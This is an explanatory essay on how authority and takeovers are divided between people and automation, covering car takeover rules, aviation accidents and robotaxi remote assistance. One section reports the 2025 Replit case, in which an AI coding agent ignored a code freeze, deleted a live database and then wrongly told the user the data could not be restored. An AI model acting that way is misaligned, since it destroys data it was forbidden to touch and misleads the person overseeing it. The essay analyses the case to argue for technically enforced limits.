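UN Regulation 157 sets the approval rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways in the European Union and many other countries. A later amendment raised the systems' maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. When the driver must take over, the system issues a "transition demand", the regulation's name for a takeover request, and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least 10 seconds after the demand before beginning a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. The manoeuvre can start sooner if the car or the system has a severe fault. For an event the system can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

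Under the regulation, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared in this manoeuvre. A car travelling at 70 mph would cover 313 metres while the system waited for the driver to take over and another 122 metres braking to a stop at that rate, 435 metres in all. The system has to deal with whatever happens in that distance, braking hard if necessary to avoid a collision.

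Ten seconds looks reasonable given the measured times. Earlier reviews, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds about right. Some drivers would still need longer, and some will be asleep or ill, so the fallback stop is probably the more valuable part of the rule. But the stop is also dangerous, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is the kind of obstacle that both BlueCruise drivers hit.

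Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as drivers get more time to respond, but only up to a point, after which takeovers get worse. Drivers who receive a request long before they can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm.

### The seconds after a takeover

Most experiments measure the time until the driver first steers or brakes, but on real roads the danger often peaks after that. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. They excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns, lane changes and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 takeovers.

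In 2,031 of these, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, and a car at 70 mph would travel 38 metres in that time.

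This does not mean that the drivers handled the car badly. A car closing on another keeps getting closer until the brakes take effect, and leaving the automation in charge might have been worse. But an emergency-braking system that disengaged as soon as the driver touched the pedal would stop assisting at a bad time.

In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the drivers began to act before the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to data from the seconds after a takeover, then applied it to the seconds before. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead more sharply than the model predicted a person would allow. Many drivers seem to step in because the car is braking later than they would. The sample may favour keen and attentive drivers, since all the recordings came from equipment based on openpilot,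 an open-source driver-assistance system, and many came from volunteers.

### Failures without a takeover request

A system can alert the person to take over only if it detects a problem. In a silent failure it detects none, so the ten seconds in the UN rule never begin and the person has to notice the problem by watching the road. Breaking Defense describes the 2016 death of Joshua Brown. His Tesla apparently failed to distinguish a white lorry trailer from the bright sky behind it, and neither he nor the car braked.

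Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through six silent failures each on a simulated city route. Three involved a visible hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The published totals cover 218 of the 288 events. In 32 of those, about 15 percent, the driver never took over. Drivers were much less likely to take over at night than in daylight. When they did take over, they had about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night, and about 1.1 seconds less with hidden hazards than with visible ones, although a clue to the hidden hazard, such as the parked vehicle, was in view for at least eight seconds.

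The true risk could easily be higher. These drivers had practised on a silent failure beforehand, and after the second or third failure they must have expected more. The researchers also counted a takeover as a success as soon as the driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake past 10 percent, and the simulator then paused. On average, drivers took over only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened, so some of these successes might have ended in a crash.

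Drivers who reported better situation awareness were more likely to take over. But they filled in the questionnaire after each event, and a driver who had just failed to stop for a pedestrian may well have given a lower score because of it. Drivers whose windshield display drew boxes around the objects the car had detected reported better awareness than those with no display. Showing the car's planned path, by contrast, made drivers trust the system more, which is not clearly an improvement when following that path would mean hitting a pedestrian.

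Another way to keep drivers involved is to have them share the steering throughout. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers overtook slower traffic in a simulator. Once in every run, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them. In one version, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to switch it off. Drivers reacted sooner and kept a larger margin from the motorcycle when they shared the steering.

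This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since people who are already steering have less to catch up on. But the experimenters defined the start of a reaction differently in the two versions, which may explain some of the difference in speed. The larger margin is better evidence because it does not depend on that definition. The experimenters had also warned the drivers, all aged 23 to 36, that the automation might cause collisions.

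### Tesla's system in fog and glare

US regulators are investigating a possible case of silent failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name. NHTSA opened the investigation in 2024 after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog, glare and other conditions that reduced visibility. In 2026 the agency raised the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The investigation was still at that stage in mid-July 2026.

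An engineering analysis is not a finding that the cars are defective, and Tesla's drivers are supposed to watch the road in any weather. Drivers can see the fog, but they cannot tell how much of the road the cameras still detect, and a car that continues smoothly gives the impression that the cameras are working well enough. If the system could measure its own loss of vision, it could warn the driver of a failure that might otherwise go unnoticed. The warning would still have to come early enough for the driver to act on it, and fog reduces how far ahead both the driver and the cameras can see.

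The same Associated Press report describes a June 2026 crash in which a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. If he believed that the car was still driving itself, he had taken over without knowing it.

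## Conflicting authority: when person and machine both act

The driver in Katy could override his car's software because Tesla gave the accelerator pedal priority over it. Authority is the power to start, stop or overrule an action. Anyone who divides a task between a person and a machine has to decide which of them holds authority at each moment, and whether each will receive a signal when the other uses it.

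Conflicts over authority often occur alongside mode confusion, but they are a different problem. Suppose someone opens an office window to cool a stuffy room, and the thermostat responds to the colder air by turning up the heating. The person may know what the thermostat is doing, but the room stays warm because nobody has decided which of them should give way. A clearer display can cure mode confusion, but resolving a conflict over authority also requires a rule and a way to make it work.

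### China Airlines Flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 with 271 people aboard was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the go lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The captain noticed within seconds and told him to disengage it, but they did not manage to cancel the mode. One of them then switched on the autopilots, which began to fly the climb while the crew were still trying to land.

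Two surfaces on an A300's tail raise and lower the nose. The pilot's control wheel moves the elevator, a hinged flap. The autopilot can also move the horizontal stabilizer, the much larger surface in front of it. In an August letter to US regulators, the NTSB (1994) reported from flight recorder data that the first officer pushed the wheel forward to lower the nose. About three seconds after the autopilots engaged, the stabilizer began moving to raise the nose, and it kept moving for 18 seconds until it reached its limit. The autopilot was correcting for his push, much as a thermostat corrects for an open window.

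For a while the two surfaces roughly cancelled each other out, and the aircraft descended towards the proper path. Then the automatic stall protection increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took the controls and soon decided to climb away instead of landing. More thrust raised the nose to 52 degrees, the speed fell to 78 knots, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, leaving only seven survivors.

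The autopilot had an override, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) explains that a hard enough push on the wheel disconnected the autopilot only from the elevator and left it in control of the stabilizer. Airbus intended the override as protection against a faulty autopilot. The manual described that purpose and prohibited pilots from overriding an autopilot that was working normally, but it gave no criterion for telling whether the autopilot was faulty.

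The Commission thought the captain either did not know that the autopilots were on or believed he could keep overriding them. The first would be mode confusion, and the second would be a mistake about authority. The mistake about authority would be understandable because he had flown the Boeing 747, and according to the NTSB, autopilots on Boeing and Douglas aircraft disconnected at any altitude when a pilot worked against them.

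The crew also had few cues that the stabilizer was moving. Airbus had originally designed a "whooler", a sound that played whenever the stabilizer moved. British regulators asked for it to play less during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing it whenever the autopilot was flying. The only remaining cues were a position indicator and a turning wheel on the central console, and the crew was flying at night in a dark cockpit.

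### The warning from Moscow

Three years earlier, the same conflict had nearly destroyed an Airbus A310 of the German airline Interflug. On 11 February 1991, its crew abandoned a landing at Moscow and pushed against the autopilot because the nose was rising too steeply. The autopilot moved the stabilizer the other way. As the aircraft climbed above 1,500 feet, the force on the controls disconnected the autopilot, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilot had left it. The aircraft pitched up violently three times and, by the NTSB's account, nearly stalled each time before the crew recovered. None of the 109 people aboard was hurt.

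The Interflug crew got the autopilot to disconnect and were still in danger, so a good disconnect rule has to take effect before the autopilot has moved the controls far. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists two similar incidents, in 1985 and 1989. In June 1993 Airbus issued a modification that made the autopilot disconnect under a force of 15 kilograms on the wheel, if the aircraft was climbing away from a landing and above 400 feet. Airbus classed the modification as "Recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it the next time the flight computers were sent for repair. None were sent in the ten months before the crash.

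The Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya. It criticised Airbus for acting slowly and explaining the earlier incidents poorly, and the French authorities for not making the modification compulsory before the crash. They made it compulsory four months afterwards. The Commission also faulted the crew for coordinating poorly and not understanding the system. Better training might have saved this flight, but three other crews had already made much the same mistake.

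The NTSB wanted force on the controls to disconnect the autopilot below 400 feet as well. Airbus replied that pilots would need only slight pressure that close to landing. Airbus has a respectable argument, since an accidental nudge that switched off the autopilot just above the runway could also cause a crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override its automation, but only for a few seconds at a time. The aircraft's larger engines tended to raise its nose further when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) was already high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moved the stabilizer to bring the nose down. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one of two angle-of-attack sensors.

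The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with switches on their control wheels. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. Repeating the movement made sense if the aircraft really was at a high angle, but a broken sensor's reading never came down, so the cycle could continue indefinitely.

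On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS for good with two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. A different crew had used them the day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, had recognised the problem and told that crew what to do.

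On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used the cutout switches. But the stabilizer was still holding the nose down, and the switches had cut off the electric trim that could have moved it back quickly, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control columns. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that they had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

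Indonesian investigators said that neither the flight manual nor the Lion Air crew's training mentioned MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines about the repeated nose-down movements and directed pilots to the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew therefore had a warning that the Lion Air crew lacked, but following it did not by itself rebalance the aircraft.

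### The four-second assumption

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement and act immediately. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column, which warns of a stall, or the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the NTSB found on both accident flights.

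Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, as Courthouse News reported. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic", according to the House report quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The first nose-down movement lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one. A four-second response would have stopped either movement before it was half complete, but a pilot who took more than ten seconds would have had to reverse all of it.

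The result came from one pilot in one test, so it is weak evidence about the average pilot. It was still a good reason to run more tests, because airline crews with several other alarms sounding were unlikely to do better than a test pilot. CBS News reported that Boeing noted the result in six internal documents but did not tell its customers or the FAA, and that no rule required it to.

Pulling back on the column, as most pilots would when the nose drops, did not stop MCAS either. In its letter about Nagoya, the NTSB had noted that aircraft from manufacturers other than Airbus had protections such as switches that cut off the trim when a pilot moves the column against it. Earlier 737s had these switches, but on the MAX Boeing made them ineffective against MCAS, because MCAS was supposed to work while a pilot was pulling back.

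The design was one of several causes. Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors, including the crew's flying and communication, and one of its investigators said the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. Still, the Lion Air pilots had to respond correctly more than 20 times, and a few weak responses were enough to lose the aircraft. Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes high, and cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Congress also tightened the law on certifying aircraft.

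### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. With less than a minute left, a controller in Zurich noticed and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The two units coordinate by radio to give opposite instructions, which in this case were for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

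The Tupolev's crew heard the controller's instruction to descend and the TCAS instruction to climb. One of the pilots pointed out the TCAS instruction, but they followed the controller. The 757's crew also descended, as TCAS had instructed, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised because it sent him no information. He was working alone at two stations, and the 757's crew reported their descent while he was busy with another flight.

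The table shows what would probably have happened if the crews had chosen differently.

| | 757 descends, following TCAS | 757 stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, following TCAS | They miss | They miss |
| Tupolev descends, following the controller | They collide | They miss |

Either authority, air traffic control or TCAS, would have been good enough if both crews had followed it. German investigators found that the rules for conflicts between the two were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual treated TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The crew had to choose between two clear instructions without a clear rule for doing so, but they were not confused about the state of any machine.

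In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, changed its procedures so that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. The crew inform the controller, who then stops giving that aircraft instructions until the danger has passed. Favouring the machine makes sense here because the two TCAS units coordinate their advice and use more current information than a controller's radar provides. A controller can see other traffic that TCAS may not take into account, but that matters less when a collision is seconds away.

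### The pedal in Katy

At Nagoya and in the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots needed more control over the automation than they had. The Katy crash on 19 June 2026 shows the opposite danger, because pressing the accelerator overrode the software and sent the car into a house. The street's speed limit was 30 mph, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

According to court records cited in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the driver pressed the accelerator at a point where the car was supposed to turn left, and the steering wheel turned right. Within six seconds the pedal was all the way down and the car was doing 73 mph. Nobody pressed the brake, and investigators found no mechanical fault. The driver told them that he had "passed out". Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack,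 and no alcohol or street drugs. His phone showed searches for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid".

Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, and the dead woman's family sued both him and Tesla. The searches suggest he was impatient with the software, but they do not show what he meant to do that evening. A medical test can miss a brief loss of consciousness. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and the agency has not yet announced a probable cause.

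Whichever account is right, the car treated a fully pressed pedal as a valid command. It usually is, such as when a driver has to get out of the way of a lorry. But a pedal sensor measures only how far the pedal has moved, so it cannot distinguish a deliberate decision from a foot on the wrong pedal or the weight of an unconscious driver's leg. The designers had not programmed the car to treat the command as a possible mistake, though six seconds of full acceleration towards a house, with no braking, would have been a reasonable ground for doing so.

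### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit is one that the operator cannot exceed while the system is working normally, whereas a soft limit resists or warns but still lets the operator push through it. For example, if a pilot pulls the sidestick of an Airbus A320 all the way back, the computers normally stop the aircraft just short of a stall. On a Boeing 777, the controls become much heavier near the stall, but the pilot can keep pulling.

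Hard limits are most useful when someone has to react at once and is likely to overdo it. With such limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull back fully and get nearly the steepest climb available without judging where the stall begins. Air France Flight 447 is indirect evidence for hard limits, because its normal protections would probably have prevented the stall if they had not switched off when the speed readings failed.

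A hard limit also depends on accurate sensor data. In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 near Bilbao. The computers wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to stalling and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The crew eventually restored normal handling by switching off some of the computers' data sources.

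The strongest argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a Boeing 747 rolled over and dived towards the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at about five times the force of gravity, roughly double the aircraft's design limit. The aircraft landed safely with bent wings and a damaged tail. A hard limit would have prevented that pull, and might have left the crew too little height to recover. The incident also gives some support to hard limits, because one might have prevented the steep roll that started the dive.

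A hard limit seems justified when the action is almost never right and the machine can measure the situation reliably. Speed on a residential street comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. If the Katy car had been limited to 50 mph, 20 over the posted limit, it would have hit the house with less than half the energy it had at 73 mph. But some speed limits on maps are wrong, and people occasionally have to flee a fire. The European Union requires speed-limit assistance in new cars and lets drivers override it by pressing the accelerator, so a European car with that feature might have done the same.

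### Instructions that an AI agent can ignore

People often set limits on AI agents by typing instructions to them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

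Nothing technical enforced Lemkin's instruction. The model took it into account along with everything else, but the agent still had the credentials to delete the database. An office that tells a new employee not to enter the archive but gives them the key relies on the employee in the same way. Telling people is usually enough, because employees understand the consequences and seldom forget an instruction within the hour. Language models also follow most instructions, but less dependably, and an agent can run a destructive command within seconds.

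Most of what is known about the case comes from Lemkin's posts and Replit's response. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of why it acted, since language models can produce a plausible explanation for nearly anything they do. The deletion is not in doubt. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

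Separating the databases is a hard limit because an agent working on the test copy cannot delete the live one. An approval prompt is a softer limit because it depends on someone reading it. Hard limits also have drawbacks. An agent with read-only access cannot repair a database that breaks overnight, and developers who are repeatedly blocked by restrictions tend to grant broader permissions. A sensible compromise is to let the agent freely do whatever is easy to undo, and to keep the credentials for permanent deletion where it cannot reach them. The backups need the same protection, since an agent that can delete both the data and its copies has complete authority over them, regardless of its instructions.

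## When a driverless vehicle asks a remote person for help

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so when its software can't confidently choose an action, the vehicle can send a question to someone in an office that may be thousands of miles away. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the person gives information or advice and the vehicle continues to drive itself.

### How a request works

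*Fleet response* (2024), published by Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car cannot determine which lane the cones close, so it sends a question, which software passes to an available agent with the right training. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, can rewind the video, and then tells the car which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or suggest a path. The car compares the reply with its sensor data and decides whether to act on it.

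The car keeps working on the problem while it waits. Its response if nobody replies depends on the company and the situation. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that Aurora's driverless trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter in the same collection gives the average wait for a reply as "a matter of seconds" and says that its cars resolve most questions before an agent answers. Waymo's cars also ask some questions as an extra check when they could confidently proceed.

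The agents do not watch any car continuously, so each request puts them into a scene they have not been following, much like a driver who looks up from a film. Rewinding the video helps them catch up, but it takes time, and Waymo scores its agents on speed as well as accuracy.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes the vehicle over the network, so delay matters much more. At 30 mph, a car travels four metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that some research suggests can make remote driving dangerous. The same delay hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for advice about traffic cones. The boundary between advising and driving is not perfectly sharp, however. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla's remote staff can drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder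 of a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is based partly on video, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

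A Waymo car stopped at a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles illegally passed the bus in all, but only the Waymo car had stopped and requested help first.

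The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have misread the video, or the cars driving past may have made it look as though the bus's signals were off. The agency has yet to publish its final report, which Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, expected to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

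The car asked in a single question whether another vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could therefore mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were not active, or both.

| What the agent sees | Accurate answer | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| A school bus with its signals on | Yes | Stay stopped |
| A school bus with its signals off | No | Proceed with care |
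| An ambulance with its lights flashing | No | Follow the rules for ambulances |
| A view too poor to tell | Neither | Stay stopped |

The last row is the most worrying because an agent who cannot see any flashing lights may answer "No" instead of "I can't tell". The NTSB has not said whether the agent had that second option. The wrong "No" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have held the car up until the bus left. A hazard analysis could have identified this difference in harm before the question was used. A safer design would use separate questions about the bus, the lights and the stop arms, and keep the car stopped unless the agent could see that the signals were off.

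Better wording would not have prevented every school bus incident. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a different fault, for which Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo had finished installing the fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. The school district had also asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused, according to Koopman.

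In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the work was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA has not published how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

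### Could the car have rejected the answer?

In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance, and all said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars do not follow unsafe paths, and gave the example of a car that waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

The car could reject that advice, at least for a moment, because its own sensors detected the cyclist. In Austin, the vehicle asked about the signals because it could not interpret them with confidence, so it had much less information to check the answer against. A vehicle can test a proposed path against its sensor data fairly well, but it is bound to be worse at checking the answer to a question it could not settle itself. The companies' assurance may therefore hold for advice that would cause an immediate collision but not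 for advice that breaks a traffic law.

Markey's office also cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt the assurance. The incident shows that a car can accept a dangerous answer, though not how often this happens. The car might still have braked if a child had stepped in front of it, but the law requires drivers to stay stopped so that a child's safety does not depend on braking.

In the report, the senator also asks whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated video. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo allows only overseas staff to work with just a foreign licence. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so video delayed by a fraction of a second should still have shown them.

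### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed replies. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that a car that makes such a request waits until an agent deals with it.

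Waymo's vehicles stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* says that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles, since Waymo had only about 1,000 vehicles in the city. Some of the stops may have been due to ordinary traffic jams.

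Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, pointed out that California often loses power, so an outage like this was foreseeable (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*).

### Why the queue grew

The number of agents a fleet keeps busy is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes. Waymo does not publish its rates, so the ones below are invented. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 agents on duty, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds.

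| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| How often each car asks | Once an hour | Every 5 minutes |
| Requests per hour | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Agents needed to keep up | About 8 | 100 |
| Result with 20 agents | Fewer than 1 request in 1,000 has to wait | Each car waits about 20 minutes |

On an ordinary day, 20 agents are more than enough. One car meets some odd cones while another finds a lorry blocking a narrow street. These events are unrelated, so the requests are spread fairly evenly over the hour. A company that looked only at ordinary days could reasonably decide it was overstaffed.

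In a blackout, every car has the same problem at once. Twenty agents can answer 40 requests a minute, so 1,000 cars each get an answer about every 25 minutes. If a car drives for five minutes before it needs to ask again, it spends the other 20 minutes waiting, so about 800 of the 1,000 cars are stationary at any moment. Staffing for average demand, even with a generous margin, fails when requests are correlated in this way.

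Waymo's real figures suggest such a shortage is plausible. If all 829 cars had been on the road at once and each had asked for help every five minutes, they would have kept 83 agents busy. Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) said the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a total of 3,000 vehicles across all its cities. But nobody outside the company knows how often the cars asked for help that day or how long each answer took.

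Staff numbers may not have been the only problem. Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays worse than the shortage alone would (Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who answered requests in the order they arrived might clear a car that was still stuck behind another. Other experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo blamed the backlog, but a worse disaster could easily cut the network too, and then adding agents would not help.

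Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help counts as Level 4, which requires a vehicle to be able to reach a safe stop by itself. He says a car that pauses where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3, because it relies on a person to resolve the problem.

### What the companies disclose

The rate at which vehicles ask for help is the most important unknown in this calculation, and all seven companies refused to give it to Markey. Waymo called it a trade secret and argued that it is a poor indicator of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests unaided. That is a fair objection to using the rate to measure autonomy, but a city trying to predict street conditions in the next blackout needs to know how sharply requests rise and how many agents are available to answer them.

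Markey's office also asked about network delays. The average one-way figures ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case, if given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |

Zoox gave a worst-case delay of 333 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report treats these delays as a serious risk but says no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The difference in delay between Waymo's US and overseas staff is a tenth of a second, which is tiny compared with the seconds an agent needs to look at the scene and reply, or with the waits during the blackout.

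Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's licence and receive training in US road rules. The report calls the use of overseas agents an unnecessary risk. The concern about road rules is reasonable, but the report offers no evidence that these agents make more mistakes, and the one wrong answer it discusses came from an agent in Michigan.

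Markey's report comes from a critic who had already asked for a federal investigation of Tesla's marketing, and it describes a "stunning lack of transparency". But its figures come from the companies' own replies, and its complaint about the missing rates of requests for help is hard to dismiss.

### Waymo's fixes and California's rules

After the blackout, Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Cutting unnecessary requests is probably a better remedy than hiring enough agents for the worst day, because it reduces demand when every car would otherwise send one. But it also removes a human check, so it is safe only if the cars assess dark junctions well. As a different safeguard, Zoox monitors how busy its agents are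 and can take robotaxis out of service when there are too many requests.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Remote assistants must have training and a valid driver's licence, which can be foreign. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and order their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but it does not apply to the cars' requests for help. A car waiting for an answer in a blocked junction may also be unable to leave an emergency zone when ordered to.

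Companies must now report "immobilizations" too, but the definition covers only vehicles that someone had to retrieve or drive away. A robotaxi that blocked a lane for 20 minutes, got an answer from a remote worker and drove on would not count. Most of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco would probably have gone unreported for the same reason.

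## Failures between one automated system and another

When one automated system passes its output to another, there may be nobody watching the exchange, whereas a Waymo car that stopped in the San Francisco blackout was waiting for a person. Such failures often begin with an interface assumption, which is something the designers of one system assume about another's output, timing or duties. Suppose an online wine shop's program sends the number 12 to a warehouse's program. The shop's programmers mean 12 bottles, but the warehouse's programmers assume that orders are counted in cases of 12. Neither program reports a fault, because the number arrives intact, and the customer gets 144 bottles instead of 12.

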